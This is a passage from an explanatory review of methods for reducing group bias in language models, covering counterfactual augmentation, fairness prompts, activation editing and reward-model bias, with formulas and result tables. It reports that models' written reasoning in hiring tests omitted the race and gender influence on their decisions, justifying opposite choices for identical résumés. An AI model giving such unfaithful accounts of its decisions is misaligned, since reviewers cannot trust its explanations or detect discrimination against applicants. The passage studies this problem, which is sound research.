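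CFG leaves the language model itself as biased as before and does not help it judge existing comments. *Prompting fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses causal reasoning to design the prompts.

### When the assumptions are false

Causal-Debias relies on a list of group words, so the model can still use any word missing from the list as evidence. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of an incomplete list on a simpler method, which penalises BERT for giving weight to 24 listed identity terms. The paper measured how often a misogyny detector ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one when both contained the same term for women. The rate was 71.0% for ordinary BERT and 78.1% with the full list. Removing just "woman" and "women" from the list lowered it to 68.6%, which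 is worse than with no debiasing.

Lists also transfer poorly between languages. Attanasio and colleagues translated theirs into Italian, but it didn't improve results on the same kind of test. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) describes a script that swapped gendered words in Maltese. Because Maltese is grammatically gendered, some of the copies contained grammatical errors, so they differed from the originals in more than gender.

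A mistaken causal graph causes a different problem. Causal-Debias assumes that group words do not influence the label, which is false if raters marked harmless comments about Muslims as toxic because of whom they were about. The swapped copies keep the wrong label, so the model learns to flag the same harmless comments about Christians too. IU may fall, but only because the model is now wrong about both groups. When a group word does determine the label, as a pronoun can in coreference resolution, the method trains the model to ignore evidence it needs.

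Even experts can disagree about the causal graph. Okanović and colleagues asked language models to reconstruct twelve causal diagrams from the variable names, five times each. GPT-6 Astra matched the reference diagram in 51 of 60 attempts, and the best open model in 36. Some of Astra's mismatches were in a content-moderation case where the protected attribute was the author's language. In the reference diagram, language influences the content of a message, while Astra's diagrams usually made content a background characteristic. The researchers consider both defensible. But the choice determines whether differences in removal rates due to content count as an indirect effect of language or a spurious one, and a user may want to remove only one of these effects.

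Some causes may also be unrecorded. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Causal Representation Learning*, note that earlier methods assume no hidden common causes. A forum's culture, for example, might shape both how people write and how raters judge them. A model trained on that forum could then mistake local habits of speech for causes of toxicity and fail on text from elsewhere.

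Finally, a model learns to ignore only the kinds of variation that its training data contain. Of the versions Zhou and colleagues tried, the one without the sentences from outside sources reduced bias the least, so word swaps alone had not provided enough variety. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, 2022) shows that augmentation may fail to produce the desired invariance when whoever creates the copies guesses the most likely context of each text, because less likely contexts can then be missing from the training data.

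### Dropout and attention entropy

Two other methods are meant to reduce a model's reliance on single words without a causal graph or a word list. The first, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that the model cannot depend on any one connection between words. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) increased dropout while pretraining a large version of BERT. They measured the correlation between the model's tendency to link "she" to a profession and the actual share of women in that profession. With more dropout, the correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.10, but accuracy on the task fell from 0.93 to 0.88. When the model predicted people's professions from their biographies, the extra dropout did not reduce gender bias.

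Attention-entropy regularisation works on the attention weights, which determine how much each word's vector draws on the other words in the text. Attanasio and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards the model for spreading these weights widely:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} - \alpha \sum_{\ell} H^{\ell}$$

Here $H^{\ell}$ is the average entropy, or spread, of the attention weights in layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. Adding this term raised BERT's result on their English misogyny test from 71.0% to 80.1%. But wider attention is not always fairer. In *Should We Attend More or Less?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) adjusted the spread after training and found that, on a set of tweets labelled for sexism, BERT did best with more spread and RoBERTa with less. Wider attention helps if the stereotyped words are close by, but it can expose the model to more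 of them if they are further away. Zayed and colleagues therefore tuned the spread separately for each model and dataset. The tuning used a fairness measure that compares sentences before and after gender words are swapped, so it still needed a word list.

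## Can prompts or activation edits make a trained model fair?

Unlike balancing and causal debiasing, which retrain the model, prompts and activation edits (changes to the internal vectors while the model runs) leave its parameters unchanged, so developers can apply them to a finished model. In early tests, adding one or two sentences to the prompt removed most of the gap between groups. When later tests added company descriptions and strict selection rules, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite such sentences. Editing the activations cut most of those gaps to under one point. Most of these results are group averages, though, so readers can learn little from them about how many individual decisions still depend on a person's group.

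### The wording of fairness prompts

| Prompt | Wording or content | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness instruction | "do not rely on stereotypes or biases regarding [race] to make predictions" | State the rule directly |
| Fairness imagination | "Imagine a world with no bias regarding [race]" | Set a scene in which stereotypes do not apply |
| Few-shot examples | One toxic and one harmless comment about each group, with the correct answers | Demonstrate equal treatment |
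| Causally structured prompt | Questions or reasoning steps chosen with the help of a causal diagram | Block the route from the group to the answer |

The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues' toxicity experiments, where the fairness instruction lowered average IU for all three generative models but the imagination prompt sometimes raised it.

Wang and colleagues credit the instruction and the imagination prompt to *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022), which measures how strongly models link jobs to genders. When a question asked directly for the gender of someone in a male-dominated job, ten open models put between 84% and 100% of the probability on "male". Versions trained to follow instructions tended to link female-dominated jobs to women more strongly than the original versions did.

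Causally structured prompts are more elaborate. *Prompting fairness*, mentioned above, designs them for social groups, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Prompting*, address biases of any kind. Their method uses front-door adjustment, a way to estimate the effect of one variable on another when a hidden factor influences both. It relies on an observed step in between, here the model's written reasoning:

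$$P(a \mid do(x)) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(a \mid r, x')\, P(x')$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer. The first factor measures how the prompt affects the reasoning. The inner sum measures how the reasoning affects the answer, averaged over other possible prompts $x'$ so that the hidden factor cannot distort the estimate. Zhang and colleagues report good results on seven language datasets, but those results are not evidence about social groups.

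### Early success on short scenarios

The best-known evidence for fairness instructions comes from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), by Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. They built a dataset, DiscrimEval, by having a language model write 96 short scenarios in which someone must make a decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, issue a visa or make a job offer. They kept 70 scenarios, all worded so that "yes" was good for the person. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 questions. A second version left out race and gender and used names that suggest them.

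Tamkin and colleagues put the questions to Claude 2.0, Anthropic's current model at the time, and recorded the probability $p$ of "yes". They converted it to log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a change in probability is hard to see when $p$ is already close to 0 or 1. A group's discrimination score is the average difference between its log odds and those of a 60-year-old white man. If his chance of a "yes" were 50%, a score of +1 would mean a 73% chance for the other group.

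Without any fairness instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and it disadvantaged people over 60. The racial and gender effects were smaller when only a name indicated race and gender. Rewriting the scenarios as bulleted lists, in emotional language or with typing errors changed the size of the effects but not the overall pattern.

The researchers then added various statements to the end of each question. In one, they told the model that discrimination is illegal. In another, they told it that the personal details were there only because of a technical quirk, and asked it to decide as if the details had been removed. Each of these two statements lowered the average score across seven characteristics to about 0.15. A score of that size would move a 50% chance to 54%.

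A model could also reach a low score by giving everyone the same answer. To check for this, Tamkin and colleagues compared the model's decisions with and without each statement. The correlation was about 0.92 for both statements, so the model still distinguished between stronger and weaker cases.

The discrimination score averages signed effects, so opposite effects in different scenarios would partly cancel out. Tamkin and colleagues warned that their scenarios were only a paragraph long, whereas real decisions may involve résumés or medical records. They also warned that different wording might have changed their conclusions.

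### Instructions that made small models worse

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried similar statements on two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They invented applicants for 20 universities and 40 kinds of job. Each university applicant had a grade average, a number of campus activities, a number of strong recommendation letters, and a name that suggested one of four racial groups. Without a fairness instruction, Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

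Their BiasScore measures individual decisions instead of this group gap. For each set of qualifications $q_i$, they compare the decisions $D$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) that the model makes for the four races:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\{D(q_i, r) : r \in \text{races}\}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $N$ is the number of profiles. A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split evenly. Dividing the score by 50 therefore gives a lower limit for the share of profiles on which the decision depended on the name, and dividing it by 43.3 gives an upper limit. The third column of this table, for Gemma's admissions decisions, comes from that calculation.

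| Statement added to the prompt | BiasScore | Profiles with differing decisions | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 27–31% | 55% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.60 | 39–45% | 30% |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 | 46–53% | 42% |
| It is very important that demographics do not influence the decision | 5.49 | 11–13% | 4% |
| Affirmative action should have no bearing on the decision | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

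The two direct instructions raised the BiasScore by 45% and 70%. In hiring, they more than doubled it, from 8.55 to over 20. The last two statements lowered the score in admissions only because Gemma rejected almost everyone. With so few acceptances, even the score of 5.49 implies that at least four in five accepted applicants would have been rejected under a name from some other group.

LLaMA mostly failed in the opposite direction. When prompted not to discriminate, it accepted nearly every applicant to the universities, and its BiasScore fell from 14.20 to 0.87.

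These results do not directly contradict those for Claude 2.0, which was a far more capable model. Nguyen and Tan also looked for prompts that bring out bias, to study its mechanism. For instance, they told Gemma that the university accepts only 1% of applicants. Their experiments show that a fairness instruction can backfire, but not that it usually does.

### Fairness through evasive answers

Telling a model to avoid bias helps only if the model can recognise bias. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*. Llama2-7B-Chat was good at identifying bias on the BBQ benchmark, but it also classified more than 90% of unbiased content as biased. It seems to have learned to judge statements by their subject rather than by whether they are fair.

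BBQ consists of questions about people from different groups. Some questions are ambiguous because the text does not contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". In the rest, the text makes the answer clear. Yang and colleagues found that some test settings lead models to choose evasive answers whatever the question, and they suspect that flawed measures explain some of the apparent success of debiasing prompts.

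Results from Lin, Li and colleagues (*Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, 2026) fit this suspicion. They tested a self-debiasing prompt, which asks the model to look for stereotypes before it answers, and a prefix prompt, which tells it to be fair. The table gives percentage accuracy on BBQ, averaged over questions about gender, nationality and religion.

| Model and prompt | Ambiguous questions | Questions with a clear answer |
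|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no fairness prompt | 54.5 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prefix | 75.1 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, self-debiasing | 87.7 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no fairness prompt | 59.0 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prefix | 82.8 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, self-debiasing | 66.1 | 74.2 |

In every case the model did better when "unknown" was correct and worse when it was not. These are average accuracies, so they don't show whether any single answer would change if the people in the question swapped groups.

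*Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several debiasing strategies, including self-debiasing and the causal prompts from *Prompting fairness*. None of them consistently stopped a model's existing bias from carrying over into its prompted answers.

### Realistic hiring prompts

The strongest challenge to fairness instructions comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models whether to interview the owners of real IT résumés, and varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias statements:

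- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- a longer warning taken from Tamkin and colleagues;
- an instruction to check for hidden assumptions;
- several paragraphs on fairness in hiring.

With only the résumé and a basic instruction, the racial gap in interview rates was about two percentage points or less in all seven models, averaged over the four statements. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from a public careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to nearly 12. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended interviews for 72% of Black candidates and 63% of white candidates with the same résumés. The gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o were about 8 and 7 points.

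Every clear gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks thought phrases about diversity in Meta's description might be responsible, but when they removed them, the gaps were of a similar size. A description of Palantir, for a job in Texas, had the same effect.

The direction matches what Tamkin and colleagues found for race and gender in Claude 2.0. They suggested that the people who rated answers during training may have had such preferences, or that the model may have overgeneralised from training examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Neither would explain the results for Gemma 2B, which favoured White and Asian applicants in Nguyen and Tan's tests.

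Small changes to the task changed the size of the gaps. When the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding, the racial gap with Meta's description fell to 0 to 4 points. It rose again to 5 to 8 points when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 here because the newer model rejected almost everyone under the strict rule. A company therefore could not assume that a prompt tested under one set of conditions would give the same result under another. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in current ones.

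### Reasoning that leaves out the group

A model's explanations can omit the bias in its decisions, so a reviewer may not spot it by reading them. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it, but only in conditions with a statistically significant gap. None of the explanations mentioned the candidate's race or gender as a factor.

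The researchers then examined Claude Sonnet 4 more closely, because its training in step-by-step reasoning might have made its explanations more faithful. In a setting where its interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and for female candidates, they found 63 résumés on which changing the name and pronouns changed the decision. The model's reasoning never mentioned that the name or pronouns had affected the decision.

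In one case, the model accepted a résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker". Its explanation for accepting Williams was that 20 years of mostly military and government IT experience would transfer to a private company, but its explanation for rejecting Baker listed that background as a weakness. Each explanation seems reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when someone compares them.

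These 63 cases are the study's only published count of changed individual decisions. The test set contained at most 120 résumés, so the decision changed at least once for more than half of them. The other results are differences in interview rates, which leave out part of the picture. Suppose that $n$ pairs of applications differ only in race. In $n_B$ pairs the model accepts only the Black candidate, and in $n_W$ pairs only the white candidate. Then

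$$\text{gap} = \frac{n_B - n_W}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{n_B + n_W}{n}$$

A gap of zero means that the two kinds of flip are equally common, not that there are none.

### Affine concept editing, step by step

A fairness instruction asks the model not to use information about a person's group. Karvonen and Marks wanted to make that information unusable. Earlier research had found that models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their internal vectors, so that moving a vector along the direction makes the text seem more or less related to the concept. Affine concept editing moves every vector to the same neutral point along such a direction. For race, it works as follows in each layer of the model:

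1. **Average the groups.** The researchers run the model on DiscrimEval scenarios about white people and about Black people and record the vectors. They average these over all words and texts to get two group means, $\mu_W$ and $\mu_B$.
2. **Find the direction.** They subtract one mean from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation $s$, so that coordinates with naturally large values don't dominate. This step is called whitening. They then scale the result to length 1:

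$$d = \frac{\mu_W - \mu_B}{s}, \qquad u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

3. **Find the midpoint.** The projection of a vector onto $u$, written $\langle v, u \rangle$, is its position along the direction. The neutral value is halfway between the positions of the two means:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle \mu_W, u \rangle + \langle \mu_B, u \rangle\big)$$

4. **Shift each vector.** Whenever the model processes a text, a program moves every vector $v$ along $u$ until its position equals $b$:

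$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u \rangle - b\big)\, u$$

The program applies the same gender correction to every input, at every word and in every layer, unlike methods that edit only when a detector flags a problem.

In an invented example with two coordinates, let $\mu_W = (8, 5)$, $\mu_B = (2, 1)$ and $s = (2, 1)$. The difference between the means is (6, 4), whitening turns it into (3, 4), and scaling gives $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The means have positions 8.8 and 2.0, so $b = 5.4$.

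| Vector for | Before | Position along $u$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A résumé with a white name | (8, 7) | 10.4 | (5, 3) |
| The same résumé with a Black name | (2, −1) | 0.4 | (5, 3) |

The two vectors become identical, so the rest of the model cannot treat them differently. This happens only because they differed purely along $u$. Any difference in another direction would remain and could change the decision.

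The group means also stay apart in this example, at (5.96, 2.28) and (4.04, 3.72), because whitening tilted $u$ away from the line between them. Full linear erasure is stricter because it makes the group means identical, so no linear classifier can recover the group from the vectors. LEACE, an earlier method, achieves this, but Karvonen and Marks point out that it suits models that summarize a text in one vector and needs detailed labels, which are rarely available for generative models. They aimed only to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, and the model can keep its general knowledge about both.

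A simpler edit, ablation, moves every vector to position zero instead of the midpoint. Zero can be far from any value the model normally produces. In preliminary trials, ablation worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### What the edit changed

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models. The table shows the results with Meta's company description. A positive gap means the model favoured Black candidates. Both columns for gaps after editing show averages over the four anti-bias statements, but the second averages the size of each gap regardless of its direction. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

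| Model | Race gap before (points) | Race gap after | Average size of gap after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 1.9 | −0.1 |

Across all tests, the average gap after editing was typically under 1 point. The largest was 2.4 points, for gender in Mistral, down from 6.8 before editing. Some gaps for single statements were larger but cancelled out in the average. The edited Mistral favoured white candidates by 3.2 points with the first statement and Black candidates by 1.8 with the fourth. The largest gaps for any single statement were 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender, both in Gemma-3 12B.

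The edit also reduced the racial gap when the résumé contained no name. Karvonen and Marks signalled race by adding a line about membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, for Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory for white ones. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured the candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. Afterwards, both favoured the candidates from Georgetown and Emory, Gemma by 2.1 points and Mistral by 1.0 point.

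This matters because the college is a proxy, and methods based on lists of sensitive words would have left it untouched. The researchers acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige and region. They argue that race was still involved, because a direction learned from unrelated scenarios about race removed most of the effect.

Closing the gap also changed the models' overall acceptance rates. With Meta's description, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before editing, and 67% of both afterwards. Mistral accepted 34% and 46% before editing, and 33% of both afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but correcting bias alone would not raise Gemma's acceptance rate above both groups' earlier rates. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 percentage points.

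In the study, the edit nearly equalises average interview rates, even in conditions where instructions fail. The study gives no flip counts for the edited models, so it doesn't show how many candidates would still get a different answer under another name.

### Erasing a subspace

Nguyen and Tan measured individual decisions after an edit. They removed a subspace of 500 directions out of the 2,048 in Gemma's vectors, rather than a single direction. They found the subspace with distributed alignment search, which uses pairs of applicants. The program replaces the part of one applicant's vector that lies in the subspace with the same part from the other applicant. It then adjusts the subspace to make the resulting decision match the one the model would make if the first applicant had the second one's name. At the best layer, the two decisions matched in up to 85% of cases.

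Let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace and $P^{\perp}$ the projection onto everything outside it. There are two ways to neutralise race:

$$h' = P^{\perp} h + P\,\bar{h} \quad \text{(averaging)}, \qquad h' = P^{\perp} h \quad \text{(projection)}$$

Averaging replaces each applicant's race component with $\bar{h}$, the average over a batch of applicants, while projection removes the component entirely. Nguyen and Tan applied each edit at only one layer, to the vector for the last token of the prompt.

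| Gemma 2B | BiasScore | Profiles with differing decisions | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no edit | 13.54 | 27–31% | |
| Admissions, averaging | 5.75 | 12–13% | +5.0 |
| Admissions, projection | 2.60 | 5–6% | +7.6 |
| Hiring, no edit | 8.55 | 17–20% | |
| Hiring, averaging | 5.31 | 11–12% | +2.3 |
| Hiring, projection | 0.00 | 0% | −64.4 |

In admissions, projection cut the share of race-dependent decisions by about 80% and left the model usable. In hiring, projection made Gemma reject everyone, as did deleting 500 random directions. Averaging was safer, but more than 10% of profiles still got different decisions under different names. LLaMA's bias fell by 32% in admissions, but neither edit worked on LLaMA in hiring.

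The subspace did not transfer well either. A subspace learned from admissions lowered Gemma's BiasScore in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67. But when the researchers presented the same kind of university application as a bulleted list instead of prose, averaging reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging within the subspace was barely better than averaging the entire vector.

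Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and deliberately took their directions from one kind of text and tested them on another. Their better results may be due to larger models, to editing every layer and word, or to the different tasks, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which.

### Masking attention heads and neurons

Other methods switch off parts of the network. Each layer has many attention heads, which pass information between words. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. The models gave far more unfair answers when they had to reply at once than when they reasoned first. The researchers' method, DiffHeads, looks for the heads that contribute most to the unfair answers and sets their output to zero. In single-question tests with immediate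 answers, this lowered the share of unfair answers from 58% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 32% to 11% for Qwen2.5 7B. Switching off random heads instead raised Llama's share to 68%. The researchers consider the harm to the models' other abilities minimal, but Llama's score on a knowledge test fell from 58.8% to 52.1%. Another language model judged which answers were unfair, and it counted refusals as fair. The percentages therefore reflect that model's judgments of individual answers, not the gap between groups or how often a decision changes with the group.

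Lin and colleagues edit single neurons, the numbers that feed into the model's choice of the next word. Their method finds words that make the model guess a particular group, such as "nurturing" for women, and estimates how much each neuron contributes to the biased guess. It then sets the most influential neurons to a constant value. On a test of whether "he" or "she" fits a sentence about a job, Llama 3.1 8B chose the stereotypical pronoun 25 points more often than the other, and one version of the edit reduced this gap to 1 point. On BBQ, the same version raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 54.5% to 74.5% and lowered it by only about 2 points on questions with a clear answer, a much smaller drop than with the self-debiasing prompt. Lin and colleagues define one of their goals as nearly the same output when only the group in the prompt changes, which is close to an IU of zero. But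 their benchmarks measure average preferences and accuracy, so a good score does not establish that the model meets this goal for any given text.

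## Can a model be trained to treat swapped copies alike?

Developers can train a classifier to give a text and its swapped copies almost the same score, though this works mainly for the group words used in training. For models that write long answers, the best methods tested so far slow the growth of individual unfairness but do not stop it. Most of these methods use swapped copies during training, as Causal-Debias does. Several also penalise the model when its outputs for the original and swapped texts differ.

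### Counterfactual data augmentation

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. It works in four steps:

1. The developer makes a two-way dictionary of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress".
2. A program copies each training text and replaces every word in the dictionary with its partner.
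3. Each copy gets the same label as its original.
4. The developer trains the model on the originals and the copies together.

If $D$ is the original dataset of texts $x$ and labels $y$, and $c$ is the swap, the new dataset is

$$D_{\text{new}} = D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

Balancing can leave a pattern in which comments containing a word such as "attack" are labelled toxic more often if they are about Muslims. CDA removes this pattern by pairing every such comment about Muslims with a copy about Christians that has the same label, so the combination of group and word no longer helps to predict toxicity.

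Lu and colleagues tested CDA on coreference resolution. They measured how much a model's score for linking a pronoun to a job changed when "she" replaced "he", and averaged the size of the change over many jobs. CDA reduced this average by 66%, and the model's accuracy score rose from 67.2 to 67.4.

### When the copies go wrong

A dictionary of word pairs is not always enough to rewrite a sentence correctly. In English, "her" can become "him" or "his", so Lu and colleagues used grammatical tags to choose between them. In languages with grammatical gender, the swap affects more words. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) gives a Spanish example in which changing a male engineer to a female one requires changing the article "el", the noun "ingeniero" and the adjective "experto" to keep the sentence grammatical.

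Lu and colleagues left gendered words unchanged when those words referred to a named person, to avoid turning "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that this can strengthen a stereotype. If a text describes Tom and continues "He is a successful and powerful executive", the copy still contains "he", so the training data now contain the association between "he" and "executive" twice.

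Hall Maudslay and colleagues paired 2,500 male first names with 2,500 female ones, matching them on both frequency and how strongly each name is associated with one gender. Matching on frequency alone might pair "Taylor" with "John", which would turn a man called Taylor into another man. They also tried replacing each document with its swapped copy with a probability of one half, because duplicating every text distorts natural word frequencies. With the name pairs, cluster purity, a measure of how clearly words that had carried a gender bias still grouped by gender, fell by 49%. The test used word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, so the size of the benefit for current models is uncertain.

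Hiding names during training is simpler but less useful. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) notes that the texts a model processes in use still contain names, which still correlate with gender.

Some swaps produce sentences that are grammatical but don't make sense in context. Garg and colleagues give the example "Christians go to church". If "Christians" is changed to "Jews", "church" must also change to "temple". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) proposes changing several sensitive words at once, and notes that researchers had tested earlier methods on short texts or on texts with a single sensitive word. Other swaps produce a sentence that makes sense but should get a different label, as when "That's so gay" becomes "That's so straight".

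CDA can also overcorrect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, measuring how often a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, where 50% is ideal. For gender, CDA lowered Llama 3 8B's rate from 60.3% to 40.1%, about as far from neutral on the other side. The copies they trained on were anti-stereotypical sentences from a bias benchmark, which may have pushed the model further than ordinary swaps in both directions would have.

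### Counterfactual logit pairing

CDA shows the model both versions of a text, but the loss still compares each version only with its label. Garg and colleagues added a term that compares the two outputs with each other. They call the method counterfactual logit pairing (CLP). Its loss is

$$L = \sum_{x} J\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathrm{E}_{x'}\,\big|\,g(x) - g(x')\,\big|$$

where $J$ is the ordinary classification error, $g(x)$ is the log odds that the text is toxic, $f(x)$ is the corresponding probability, $x'$ is a randomly chosen swapped copy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

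The baseline scores for "Some people are gay" (0.98) and "Some people are straight" (0.02) correspond to log odds of about 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair would add 7.8 to the penalty before it is multiplied by $\lambda$. After training with $\lambda = 5$, both sentences scored 0.14 and the penalty for the pair was close to zero. With CDA, the scores were still 0.82 and 0.11.

Garg and colleagues used 35 identity words in training and held out others for testing. They also tried blindness, which replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder. The swap gap in this table is the average absolute change in score, in percentage points, for harmless comments of up to ten words. The last two columns show the average difference in error rates between identity groups.

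| Method | Swap gap, trained words | Swap gap, new words | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Blindness | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| CDA | 12.7 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| CLP, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 7.1 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| CLP, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.7 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| CLP, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.2 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 11.2 |

Strong CLP almost eliminated the differences for words used in training but helped only a little with new words, so the model had mostly learned to ignore the words on the training list. None of the methods much changed the model's overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones.

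Strong CLP also halved the false positive gap but widened the false negative gap. The researchers looked at 83 toxic comments that the baseline caught and the model with $\lambda = 5$ missed, and judged that 27 of them would not have been equally toxic about another group. A model that has learned to disregard identity words will tend to miss such comments. Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not solve the problem, because the model's vectors for different identity words still became similar, so it treated swapped copies of toxic comments alike too.

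### Why reinforcement learning makes a model less even-handed

CLP needs a score to compare between two texts. A chatbot's answer to a question about savings or health has no such score, and two answers can give the same advice in different words. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, address this problem in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They first ask how ordinary training affects the answers.

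Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. Adding five points to every answer for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so rewards for different prompts need not be on the same scale.

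Demir and colleagues then trained the language model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In each round, the model writes 16 answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The program subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mention people produced a model that was nearly invariant to group but not very helpful. During the 1,000 steps of GRPO that followed, the model became more helpful, but the gap between groups on DiscrimEval grew and its accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment fell.

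To find out why, the researchers took answers without group words from the starting model. They scored each answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with the group in the prompt swapped. Any difference in reward had to come from the prompt.

| Result | Race (white minus Black) | Gender (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with a higher reward under the white or male prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |
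| Average difference in reward | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Difference for answers written to the white or male prompt | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Difference for answers written to the Black or female prompt | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The general advantage of about 0.24 does no harm in GRPO, because subtracting the average removes anything that all answers to a prompt share. But the last two rows show that answers scored better under the prompt they were written for than the general advantage can explain, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This smaller effect remains, so GRPO rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the group, even when the group is irrelevant.

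Suppose, as an invented example, that a man and a woman ask the same question. For the man, the reward model gives a direct list 6 points and a warm, reassuring answer 4. For the woman, it gives the list 3 and the warm answer 5. Standardising the scores within each prompt gives the higher-scoring answer +1 and the other −1. Training then makes lists more likely for men and reassurance more likely for women, and no step in the procedure compares the man's answers with the woman's.

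Other reward models favour different groups. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "I am a woman" at the start of otherwise identical answers. A reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit preferred the answer with that sentence to the one without it 98.8% of the time. Adding the sentence to the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points. Across four Reddit datasets, reward models favoured "woman" over "man" and usually "black" over "white". On a dataset of machine-written answers from Anthropic, they instead preferred answers with no identity statement, and often favoured "white" over "black".

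The training data seem to be the main cause of the bias. The language models differed in their biases before preference training, but those trained on the Reddit data had similar biases afterwards. Kumar and colleagues also trained a reward model on extra copies of each comparison, with identity statements added at random and the human preference left unchanged. The statements then affected the model's scores much less, with little loss of accuracy. Training on racial statements also somewhat reduced the effect of gendered ones, and vice versa.

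### Four ways to compare the two prompts

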